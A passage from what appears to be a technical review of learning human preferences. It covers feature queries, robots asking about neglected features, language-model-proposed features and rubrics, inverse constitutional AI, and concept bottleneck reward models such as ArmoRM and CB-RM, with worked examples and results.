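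They also tested it on flight booking, using descriptions that people had written for an earlier study, such as "american or delta prefered". GPT-4 turned each description into a list of the features it mentioned. Although the descriptions were messy, the combined method beat plain comparisons across 20 reward functions.

However, all 31 extra pairs depend on one remark. If the person cared about height but forgot to mention it, the algorithm repeats the mistake in the 16 pairs whose heights are swapped. Peng and colleagues limit the damage by swapping values only within the pair. Trying every possible height would have assumed that height never matters to this person, when it may just not have mattered in this comparison.

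In their user study, 36 people answered 30 queries each, with a separate group of 12 for each type of query. The rewards learned from their answers showed the same pattern as in the simulations. People who answered questions about every feature took longer (p = 0.03) and were more frustrated (p = 0.01) than those who only compared mushrooms. People who compared mushrooms and described their reasons showed neither difference, although they had more to do. Peng and colleagues conclude that descriptions feel more natural, but with 12 people in each group, the lack of a difference could also be due to chance.

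More importantly, the researchers gave these people a reward function, trained them to calculate each mushroom's score from it, and asked for preferences that matched the scores rather than their own tastes. The study shows that people can report reasons they have just read, which is easier than working out their own.

The method is also harder to apply to text. Peng and colleagues point out that swapping the toxicity of two written responses is not as easy as swapping the heights of two mushrooms in a table of numbers. And some preferences don't break down into features. A person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about size, colour or bounce.

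### Finding the features a teacher neglected

Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and move it past a laptop at a distance of 10 cm one time and 40 cm the next. The robot has a feature for distance from the laptop, but it can't tell from these demonstrations how much that feature matters. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May 2026, looks for features that the demonstrations haven't taught well and asks about them.

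It gives the Boltzmann model a separate β for each feature, to represent how much attention the person paid to it:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + … + βₙθₙΦₙ(ξ))

The demonstrations depend only on the products βᵢθᵢ. A person who doesn't care about the laptop (θᵢ = 0) therefore behaves just like one who cares but isn't paying attention (βᵢ = 0).

The robot first measures how much each feature's total varies across about ten demonstrations. A variance that is large for one feature may be small for another, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to each feature and others who ignore it, and record the typical variance for each group. The robot then infers which set of neglected features would best explain the variances it measured.

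Next, it uses a fixed template to tell the person, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that feature. When it fits the weights, it assumes that the new demonstrations are reliable about the laptop and the old ones about every other feature.

The researchers tested this on a real robot arm with 12 people, who each gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features. In one condition the robot just asked for demonstrations, in another it first performed the task as it had learned it so far, and in the third it named the neglected feature. The score measured the quality of the paths that the learned reward selected, from 0 for the worst available path to 1 for the best. The extra demonstrations raised the score by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions.

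The explanation alone didn't achieve this. When the robot treated all demonstrations as equally reliable, the score fell by 0.017 even after an explanation. When the researchers applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. A correct assumption about what the person was concentrating on seems to help. The robot can only make that assumption if it has just given an explanation, because people who had merely watched it often focused on the wrong feature.

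The short explanation was also ambiguous. Some people took "uncertain about the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible. Five of the 12 participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

#### Neglect or indifference?

A feature can vary because the person doesn't care about it, and asking for demonstrations would then waste their time. To avoid this, the researchers first use a language model (GPT-5.2) to remove features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task, such as the distance to an apple. The request itself serves as a second check, because if the distance to the laptop still varies when the person is concentrating on it, the robot can conclude that they don't care about that distance.

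Both answers have gaps. The filter represents a typical person, so the robot would never ask about the apple, even if someone had an unusual concern about it. A person told to focus on the laptop may take care around it only because the robot brought it up. The user study couldn't check this because the researchers told everyone that all four features mattered. They suggest that a future version first ask whether the feature matters, which is the simplest kind of feature query.

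The opposite mistake is also possible. If the laptop always stands in the same far corner, its distance may hardly vary even though nobody is thinking about it. The researchers mention constant features as one cause of poor teaching, but a test for high variance would tend to miss them.

#### Asking for a choice instead of another demonstration

A person who struggled to demonstrate something the first time may struggle again. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026), from the same team, proposes using comparisons for the follow-up. It begins with the same diagnosis, but uses it to edit the robot's beliefs about the weights. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that the weights of irrelevant ones are close to zero. It then picks the comparisons it expects to be most informative. Since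 most of its uncertainty is now about the neglected features, it mainly shows people paths that differ on those.

In simulation, this improved the quality of the selected paths by 13.0% over standard comparison learning after five queries, and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four queries in a kitchen scene with two neglected features. If the diagnosis wrongly flags a well-taught feature, the robot discards good information and performs worse at first, until the comparisons replace that information.

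The robot can also tell people which feature to focus on when they compare options. This helped at first, but when only one feature had been neglected, performance peaked after a few queries and then declined. People who only look at the distance to the laptop give the robot no information about how to trade that distance off against spilling the coffee.

Another 12 people tested the method by watching and comparing ten pairs of simulated paths per task. The edited beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward (both p < 0.001), and the combination worked best. Explanations also reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. These participants reported far less physical effort than the people who had moved the real arm in the May study (3.8 against 31.7), but their overall workload wasn't significantly lower.

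This study tests the robot's questions but not its ability to diagnose which feature a teacher neglected, because the researchers told the robot which feature it was. The original demonstrations came from a simulated teacher, and the real arm only carried out some final paths learned from simulated answers. When the neglected feature was the distance to a cat, the arm carried a knife closer to the cat under the standard method and kept it away under the new one.

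### Do people know their own reasons?

Feature queries rely on people knowing why they prefer something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often don't. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

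Nisbett and Wilson argue that people infer the causes of their choices, rather than observe them, by asking themselves what a plausible reason would be. Their reports are accurate only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

Researchers dispute how far this extends. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, but added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. Critics have objected to some of their statistics and argued that people can access their reasons under some conditions. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed because it was widely cited but no research programme had continued its experiments.

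The theory is fairly reassuring for a robot carrying coffee. A laptop is easy to notice and an obvious concern, so people who say they chose a path because of the laptop are probably right. Explanations are less reliable when the real cause doesn't sound like a reason. Someone who picks the second video because it came second will probably give a sensible reason instead, such as clearance. In the worked example, that answer would lead the robot to put 66% of its belief on a weighting that may have nothing to do with the choice.

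Basu and colleagues tested what happens when people name the wrong feature more often than the algorithm expects. Performance dropped towards that of plain comparisons, but not below it. But their simulated errors were random, and random errors tend to cancel out over many answers. If people consistently give the most plausible reason instead of the real one, more answers will make the robot more confident in the wrong reason.

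### Someone still has to write the list

All of these methods also need a list of features before the first question. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that people must be able to understand the features. This was true of their seven driving features, but they note that it won't always be, particularly when a neural network has learned its features from raw data.

Gopalakrishnan and Soni (2020), in *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like*, start with an empty model of a user's taste in adverts and add a feature only when the user mentions liking or disliking it. However, the users are simulated, and the list of features is only partly open because they can only mention features from a fixed pool of 200.

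A feature query can make matters worse if the right feature isn't on the list. Suppose someone prefers path A because it avoids a phone, but the robot's answer choices are clearance from the laptop, steadiness and speed. Clearance from the laptop is the closest answer, and the formula treats it like any other. Saying "I don't know" wouldn't alert the robot to the missing feature either, since in Basu and colleagues' model that answer means the listed features mattered about equally.

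## Features written by language models

Feature queries work only if someone has already written a list of features, and traces work only if the person can identify what is missing. A language model can help with both problems because it has learned from large amounts of text in which people explain what they like and why. If someone steers a cup of coffee around a laptop, the model can guess that the laptop is the reason and write code to measure the distance between the two. Such guesses take little work to generate, but it is hard to find out whether they are right.

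### Asking what a demonstration did better

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, introduced ALGAE, a method that alternates between asking a language model for a missing feature and fitting weights. Suppose a robot only has a feature for distance from its goal, and a person demonstrates carrying coffee around a laptop. ALGAE then works like this:

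1. The robot fits its weights to the demonstration and plans the best path it can, which goes straight over the laptop.
2. GPT-4o, a language model, receives both paths as lists of coordinates, with a description of the task and the scene. It has to name one new feature that explains what the person's path did better, such as distance from the laptop.
3. GPT-4o writes code that calculates this feature from the robot's state.
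4. The robot adds the feature, fits all the weights again and plans a new path. If the new path is close enough to the demonstration, the robot stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

The robot's faulty path shows what its current reward gets wrong, and a language model can interpret the path more easily than a list of weights. To test how much the path helps, Peng and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to list all the features at once from the description alone. It tended to include many irrelevant ones.

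The robot's paths in new situations were scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). When the laptop was moved after training, a simulated arm using ALGAE scored 0.93. Asking a language model for all the features at once gave 0.54, and asking for the weights as well gave 0.61. A reward learned from raw states scored 0.38, no better than picking paths at random. But when the missing feature was distance from a person, ALGAE scored 0.53, the same as asking GPT-4o for the whole reward.

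The researchers also tested ALGAE on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, using three demonstrations for each of three tasks. One task was to carry a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. ALGAE outperformed asking GPT-4o for the whole reward by a larger margin than in simulation, because the room contained more objects and GPT-4o wrote unnecessary features for them.

In the simulated tests, however, the check in step 4 used the true features to measure how close the two paths were. A robot that had those features wouldn't need ALGAE. In practice a person would have to decide when the robot's behaviour was good enough, which Peng and colleagues didn't test.

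### Asking what explains a change in behaviour

Another method starts from two demonstrations that differ for no obvious reason. Suppose the instruction is "throw away the can". In one demonstration, a person drives the robot across a shirt on the floor, and in another, they steer it around a drill. The instruction doesn't mention either object, so something else must explain the detour.

Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, give GPT-4 the instruction and a description of two scenes, and tell it that the person behaved differently in them. They don't describe the person's movements, which are hard to put into words. GPT-4 lists hidden preferences that could explain the difference, such as "avoid electronics", and gives each a probability. If one preference is clearly more probable than the others, the robot accepts it; otherwise, it asks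 the person.

GPT-4 then receives a second query about which objects matter, given that preference. The robot blanks out everything else in its camera image and learns to imitate the demonstrations from what remains. It faces the same problem of choosing what to attend to, although it never learns a reward function.

Simulated tests covered nine preferences that most people share, such as sweeping food around a stove only when it is hot. The method usually beat a version that chose the relevant objects from the instruction alone, but the difference was significant for only four of the nine. For personal preferences, such as a favourite food, GPT-4's probabilities were more spread out (p = 0.005), which gave the robot a signal to ask. Twelve people found describing such preferences much less effort than editing a list of relevant objects. Robots trained on their answers succeeded more often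 than robots that relied on GPT-4's guesses. A Spot robot that had only seen a person avoid a drill also avoided a laptop.

But the spread of probabilities only measures how evenly GPT-4 divides probability among its own guesses. A drill is both sharp and electronic. If the person was worried about the sharp end but GPT-4 assigns a high probability to electronics, the robot won't ask the person which reason was right.

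### Three edits from one correction

ALGAE can only add features, but FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, can also broaden and remove them. Suppose a robot has a feature for its distance from a wooden bowl, and someone says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX passes this correction through three operations, each using GPT-4o.

**Add.** GPT-4o decides whether the existing features already cover the correction. They don't, so it proposes distance from the laptop and writes the code.

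**Generalise.** GPT-4o describes the intention behind the correction in a sentence or two, for example that the person wants to protect electronic devices from spills. It then checks each feature against this intention and broadens the features that the intention applies to. Every object in the scene has a list of properties. The laptop's are "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic". GPT-4o chooses "electronic", so the feature now covers phones too.

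**Mask.** GPT-4o considers each feature separately and decides whether the robot needs it. The bowl doesn't matter for this task, so GPT-4o removes its feature. This operation comes last so that GPT-4o judges the features in their final form.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. The correction only affects which features the robot has, so if someone adds "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX doesn't use the "even further".

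The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE and two other methods. The mask-only method starts with a long list of features and removes those that seem irrelevant. The unstructured method asks GPT-4o for a complete new list in one go. The table shows the average scores in the grid-world tests, where 1 is again the best.

| Method | Missing feature | Feature too narrow | Missing and irrelevant features | All three faults |
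|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-only (ALGAE) | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Mask-only | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Unstructured | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The unstructured method used the same language model as FLEX, but its results were erratic. It did almost perfectly when there were two faults and badly in what should have been the easiest case. Breaking the request into smaller questions made GPT-4o more reliable, but in 105 trials of each operation it still made the wrong edit 9 times when adding, 6 times when generalising and 4 times when masking. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one of them.

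A simulated robot arm then faced sequences of five corrections. In the coffee sequence, the user first asks the robot to go near the bowl, wrongly thinking that this matters, and then to avoid the laptop. Next, the bowl overlaps with the laptop, so the two features conflict and the user tells the robot to ignore the bowl. In the fourth scene, a phone overlaps with the laptop. The robot avoids both, which satisfies the user, but it may have a feature for only the laptop. This fault would show only in the fifth scene, where the phone appears without the laptop. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated spurious features.

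Twelve people then typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, understanding what they meant and not changing things they hadn't asked it to change. They rated it significantly higher than the mask-only method only for understanding. The researchers had chosen the preferences, as in several earlier studies, and showed participants the path to aim for.

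These people watched a simulated arm, because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically. For the real-robot test, the researchers combined the typed corrections with demonstrations that an expert had recorded on a physical arm, and learned the rewards afterwards. FLEX had learned the right reward by the end of each sequence, while the other methods again got worse. The test shows that FLEX can handle real people's wording and real demonstrations, but nobody has yet used it to correct a physical robot and watched the robot respond.

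### Compressing comparisons into principles

With language models, the feedback usually consists of thousands of comparisons that people have already made. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, or constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this by looking for a short constitution that would lead a language model to make the same choices as the people.

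The algorithm shows a language model each pair of responses and which one the person preferred, and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Many of these principles are nearly identical, so the algorithm groups similar ones and keeps one from each group at random. It then tests each remaining principle on all the pairs by asking the language model which response the principle favours, or whether it is irrelevant. The algorithm discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs or that favour the rejected response more often than the preferred one. It ranks the rest by how many more pairs they get right than wrong, and the top few become the constitution.

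Testing whether a constitution works is hard because language models already share many of people's common preferences. On AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons by human annotators, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without a constitution as with one. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every choice, so that the rejected response counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution. With one learned from 65 comparisons, it agreed with 66% of those in a separate test set, which shows that the algorithm had found principles GPT-4o wouldn't have followed by default.

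Without the testing step, constitutions built from the proposed principles did no better than guessing on reversed data. A language model's first ideas about why people chose something can therefore be useless until someone checks them against the choices.

Constitutions can also reveal habits that annotators might not admit to. On about 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of people's choices. On AlpacaEval, preferring numbered lists matched 73% of choices in the 12% of pairs where it applied. Findeis and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove causation. People may have chosen long responses for some other quality those responses tend to have, and several different constitutions might fit the same data equally well.

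### From reasons to directions

A constitution leaves the weighting of its principles to the language model. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) instead turns written reasons into numerical features, so that a standard reward model can learn a weight for each.

Their starting point is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text. Theirs has 4,096 numbers. A reward that weighs each of them separately has 4,096 weights, far too many to learn from one person's 20 choices. Their method finds 10 or 15 meaningful directions in this space, in five stages:

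1. **Sample pairs.** The method picks 100 pairs of options, such as films, including both similar and very different ones.
2. **Elicit reasons.** A language model writes five reasons for choosing each option in a pair, which gives 1,000 reasons in total.
3. **Condense them.** The language model groups the reasons into about 50 themes and turns these into a short list of features, with a description of both ends of each scale. "Emotional depth", for example, runs from "emotionally neutral" to "highly emotional".
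4. **Score the options.** For each feature, the language model compares pairs of options and decides which has more of it. A Bradley–Terry model turns these verdicts into a score for every option. The language model judges each pair twice, in both orders, and the method discards inconsistent verdicts.
5. **Find the directions.** For each feature, a regression finds a direction v in the embedding space such that v · (an option's embedding) is as close as possible to the option's score.

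The resulting feature space has ten named axes. When someone chooses one film over another, the method measures how far apart the two films are along each axis and learns ten weights instead of 4,096.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two preregistered studies, with hypotheses and analysis plans published in advance. In one, 450 people judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was "more ethical or understandable". In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers measured how well a model could predict a choice that hadn't been used to fit it.

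About a third of the people in each study only made choices. Predictions of their choices were 8.1 percentage points more accurate with the ten named directions than with ten random directions for dilemmas, and 6.8 points more accurate for films (both p < 0.0001). So having fewer weights to learn doesn't fully explain the gain.

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat. Principal components analysis (PCA) is a harder one. It finds the ten directions along which the options differ most, without using a language model or naming the directions. The named directions did better than PCA on dilemmas and about as well on films. They also have the advantage that people can read and correct them.

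#### Letting people edit the model's conclusions

The other participants could do this. After each choice, they saw three conclusions that the model would draw, such as "You aren't into action intensity". One group could keep or remove each conclusion, and another could change its strength on a five-point scale. The model averaged these answers into a list of suggested weights, θ̄, and then chose its weights θ to minimise

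−Σ log σ(θ · u) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here u is the difference between the chosen and rejected options on the ten features, and σ is the logistic function. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards the person's edits. A larger μ gives the edits more influence relative to the choices.

The next table compares this with a model that used the same ten features but ignored the edits. Accuracy is in percentage points. People used a six-point scale to rate which model's summary of their tastes they preferred, and a positive average favours the edited model.

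| Study | Type of edit | Change in accuracy | Preference for the edited summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas | Change the strength | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films | Change the strength | +2.6 | +1.37 |

In the third row, people clearly preferred one model's summary and rated its predictions as more accurate, even though it predicted their choices no better than the other model. This may be because they had just approved many of the statements behind the summary, so it sounded familiar. Whatever the reason, people's approval of a description of their preferences isn't good evidence that it is accurate.

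The accuracy gains from editing also depend on choosing μ well. The table uses values that the researchers selected afterwards on other participants' data. With the values the website used during the studies, the changes were +1.8 and +1.1 points for dilemmas and +0.1 and +0.5 points for films, and only the +1.8 change was significant. The edits helped most after a few choices, when the model had little other information.

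#### Poor coverage of chatbot responses

Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the method to responses from language models, the most relevant case for RLHF. The method produced 15 features, including conciseness, structure, clarity and depth. Together they captured 6.2% of the variation between the responses' embeddings, about a seventh of what the best possible 15 directions would have captured. The features for films, dilemmas and wines captured 14.6% to 17.2%.

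Low coverage means that the 15 features leave out most of the ways in which responses differ. The features may still be good, because most differences between two responses have nothing to do with which is better, and a feature that varies little, such as whether a medical answer includes a vital warning, can decide the choice. The researchers didn't test whether the features predict people's choices between responses, so the gains for films and dilemmas may not carry over.

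### Learning what to put in a scoring rubric

A more direct approach for language models is to learn rubrics, which are written criteria such as "includes the relevant safety warnings". A language model acts as a judge and checks each response against them. The judge can write its own rubrics for each request, but these tend to be generic. For example, most competent responses are clear and complete, so checking for those qualities doesn't help the judge choose between them. In *C2* (2026), a reward model that reasons before it judges even became less accurate when it used rubrics it had written itself.

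Several recent methods learn rubrics from preference comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) alternates between training a rubric writer and a judge, rewarding both when the judge picks the response people preferred. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) learn rubrics without training a neural network. For each comparison, a language model writes a rubric, checks whether it leads to the right choice, and revises it if not. An algorithm then selects a small set of rubrics that overlap as little as possible.

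Qwen3-8B, a small model used as the judge, scored 80.9% on the RewardBench 2 benchmark with rubrics from only 70 comparisons. A black-box reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 78.2%. The judge already scored about 74% without the rubrics, so it had learned most of what it needed beforehand, and the result doesn't show that 70 comparisons contain as much information as 26 million.

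#### Support Vector Rubrics, step by step

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, treat rubrics as the features of a reward function and learn their weights. They train on about 36,600 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

A language model first reads each pair of responses and writes rubrics that would distinguish them. The method then removes duplicates, leaving a bank of rubrics that it can use for any request. For rubric i, the judge decides whether each response passes and which is better on that rubric. These verdicts combine into a score zᵢ. A pass against a fail counts as 1, and being the better response adds 0.25, so the score ranges from −1.25 to 1.25.

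The overall margin between responses A and B is

F = Σ αᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the rubric's general importance, which is the same for every request and can't be negative. The factor αᵢ is the rubric's relevance to the current request. A small neural network calculates αᵢ from the words in the request. It is exactly zero for most rubrics, so a rubric about code has no effect on a question about medicine.

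Suppose someone asks whether they can take two medicines together. The rubric "warns about dangerous interactions" has a relevance of 0.6 and a weight of 2, and "is concise" has a relevance of 0.4 and a weight of 0.5. Response A gives the warning and B doesn't, so the first score is 1.25. Both are concise, but B is slightly more so, which makes the second score −0.25. The margin is

0.6 × 2 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.45

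Training minimises log(1 + e^(−F)) for each pair, where A is the response that people preferred. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with F as the difference in reward, so a margin of 1.45 corresponds to an 81% chance of preferring A. A second term penalises choosing several rubrics with nearly the same meaning.

The method then finds pairs it gets wrong or only just gets right. For each, a language model writes a new response that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one in some important way. The method uses these responses to create new rubrics, and drops rubrics that have little weight or repeat others. Training takes three rounds. To judge a new pair, the method picks the six most important rubrics for the request before it processes either response.

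Sun and colleagues tested the method on RubricBench, a set of comparisons in which superficial qualities often point to the wrong answer. Every row in this table except the first uses GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Black-box reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B) | 61.0% |
| Judge without rubrics | 55.2% |
| Judge with its own rubrics | 59.0% |
| Judge with learned rubrics | 82.8% |
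| Judge with rubrics written by people | 83.1% |

The judge is much larger than the black-box model, so comparing the two directly isn't quite fair. But without rubrics the judge did worse than the black-box model, so the judge's size can't explain the gain. The choice of benchmark is a bigger concern. RubricBench consists of cases where good criteria should help most, and on more general benchmarks Sun and colleagues only describe their method as competitive with specialised reward models. Even on RubricBench, the learned rubrics scored 83.8% on safety, compared with 92.5% for rubrics written by people. The researchers attribute this gap to rare but serious distinctions, such as when a model should refuse.

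#### Accurate rubrics can still be the wrong ones

A rubric can predict preferences well without accurately describing what the task requires. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made a rubric writer better at predicting preferences but reduced the fidelity of its rubrics. Training a language model with rubrics that predicted preferences more accurately also didn't always produce a better model.

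Agreement with existing reward models is also an unreliable test. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a rubric-based reward model ranked the responses of two language models much as black-box reward models did, and agreed with them less on a third model's responses. But black-box models can learn to reward flattery if annotators liked it, so a rubric-based model that disagrees with them may be the better one.

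### Plausible reasons and real ones

All these methods rely on a language model to propose the reasons, and it is likely to propose ones people commonly give. This works well for spilled coffee. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE only works where the language model's predictions match the desired behaviour, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* names personal and counterintuitive preferences as a weakness of FLEX.

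The problem is clearest in *From Weights to Words*. The language model generates the ten features before anyone has made a choice, so they describe why people in general might prefer one film to another. People's choices only determine the weights. If someone picks films by their running time, no weighting of features like emotional depth and humour can express that. Inverse Constitutional AI and the rubric methods do give the language model people's preferences, but it still has to produce the right reason for them. *What's In My Human Feedback* (2025) instead looks for features in the responses first and names them afterwards.

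Testing the proposals against people's choices removes only the reasons that don't fit those choices, so a wrong reason can still pass. If annotators prefer longer responses and longer responses are usually more thorough, "select the more thorough response" will pass the test even if the annotators never considered thoroughness. There is even less data to test with when it all comes from one person. Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users from 9 and 12 comparisons, too few to set any aside for testing. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) keeps a rubric only if enough of the user's past writing satisfies it. This rules out rubrics that contradict the person's habits, but it can keep a rubric for a habit the person doesn't care about, such as writing short sentences.

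Asking the person to confirm a reason suggested by a language model may not show that the reason is correct, because people also tend to pick whatever sounds plausible when they explain their own choices. If the person agrees, both may be relying on the same common assumptions. The film study shows that people can easily endorse a description that doesn't improve predictions.

Testing the possible reasons separately and seeing what the person does is more informative. If someone steered around the drill, the robot's owner could put a radio on the floor, and then a pair of scissors, to find out whether the person avoided the drill because it was electronic or because it was sharp. This is harder with written responses, because a response that is longer but no more thorough is likely to be worse in other ways too.

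## Concept bottleneck reward models

A concept bottleneck builds the criteria for judging responses into the reward model. One part of the network scores a response on named concepts, such as correctness or clarity, and a second part calculates the reward from those scores. A reward model that uses rubrics instead needs a language model to check every response against written criteria. With a concept bottleneck, anyone who disagrees with a score can change it by hand and see how the reward changes.

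### The original concept bottleneck

The design comes from image recognition, where Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and applied it to modern neural networks. One of their tasks was to grade the severity of arthritis from a knee x-ray. A first network, g, predicts ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. A second network, f, predicts the severity from those ten numbers, without access to the x-ray x:

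prediction = f(g(x))

The training data includes the correct concepts for each image, and Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts, and f separately learns to predict the severity from the correct concepts.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising the error in the severity plus λ times the error in the concepts. If λ is small, the concept scores can drift away from what their names mean whenever this improves the final prediction.

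The second task was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The table compares the results with those of a standard network without concepts. Arthritis severity runs from 0 to 3, and its prediction error is given as root-mean-square error.

| Training | Error in arthritis severity | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
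| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, probably because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. Preferences between chatbot responses are harder to predict this way because there is no agreed list of concepts that determines which response people prefer.

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist correcting the network by replacing predicted concepts with the correct ones from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in predicted severity from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results when they corrected all ten, since f had learned from correct concepts. But in a joint model with λ set to only 0.01, corrections made the predictions slightly worse, because the model's concept scores didn't match their names well.

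The choice of what to correct also matters. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that a well-informed choice could reduce the error more than ten times as much as the existing baseline with the same number of corrections.

A bottleneck can also protect against spurious features. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background for training and swapped the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck model misidentified 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so that attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the bottleneck model was less likely to associate it with any one of them. The bottleneck helps only if the concepts are less correlated with the spurious feature than the final label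 is.

*What's in the Bottle?*, a survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), found over 100 papers on concept bottlenecks as of May 2026. More than 80% dealt only with images. Researchers increasingly use language models to propose the concepts and vision-language models to detect them, which saves labelling by hand. Most bottlenecks use continuous scores and a simple linear predictor. The survey found few studies with real users, and these often tested whether the concept names made sense rather than whether people could use them to find mistakes. Most of the evidence that people can correct these models therefore comes from simulated corrections like those of 2020.

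### ArmoRM: ratings weighted by request

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar design to language models. Its reward model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 ratings for each response, including helpfulness, honesty, safety and the readability of code. It learned to predict them from eight datasets, some rated by people and some by GPT-4.

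The researchers took an existing black-box reward model, removed its final layer and froze the rest. They fitted a linear regression to predict the ratings from the network's internal vector. A second, smaller network takes only the request as input and gives each rating a weight. The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the ratings. Safety should get more weight when a request could lead to a dangerous answer, and helpfulness should get more when the request is a maths question.

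Most of the ratings rise with the verbosity of a response, and ArmoRM can't penalize verbosity because it has no negative weights. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each rating, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted rating is uncorrelated with verbosity across a reference dataset. But the adjusted ratings could still rise with verbosity for some kinds of request and fall for others.

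On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, ArmoRM scored 89.0, while the black-box model that supplied its frozen layers scored 83.6. ArmoRM gained most on difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), and did slightly worse on ordinary chat. However, ArmoRM also learned from numerical ratings, which contain more detail than comparisons. This extra information, rather than the bottleneck, may explain the improvement.

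### CB-RM: correcting a reward by hand

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, criticise ArmoRM for including several versions of the same concept and for never testing how accurate its concept scores are. Their own model, CB-RM, calculates the reward of response y to request x as

r(x, y) = g(x) · f(x, y) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_Kc_K

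Here f scores the response on K concepts, and g sets each concept's weight for the request. (The 2020 notation was the reverse, with g as the concept network.) The difference between two rewards goes into the usual Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Response A says two weeks, and response B says a few days. CB-RM gives correctness a weight of 2, clarity a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.5.

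| Response | Correctness | Clarity | Brevity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.2 |
| A, after a correction | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.2 |

At first the model gives A a 60% chance of being preferred. A person who knows that two weeks is wrong lowers A's correctness score to 0.2, and the chance falls to 27%. With a black-box reward model, the same person would see only that A scored 2.6 and B scored 2.2.

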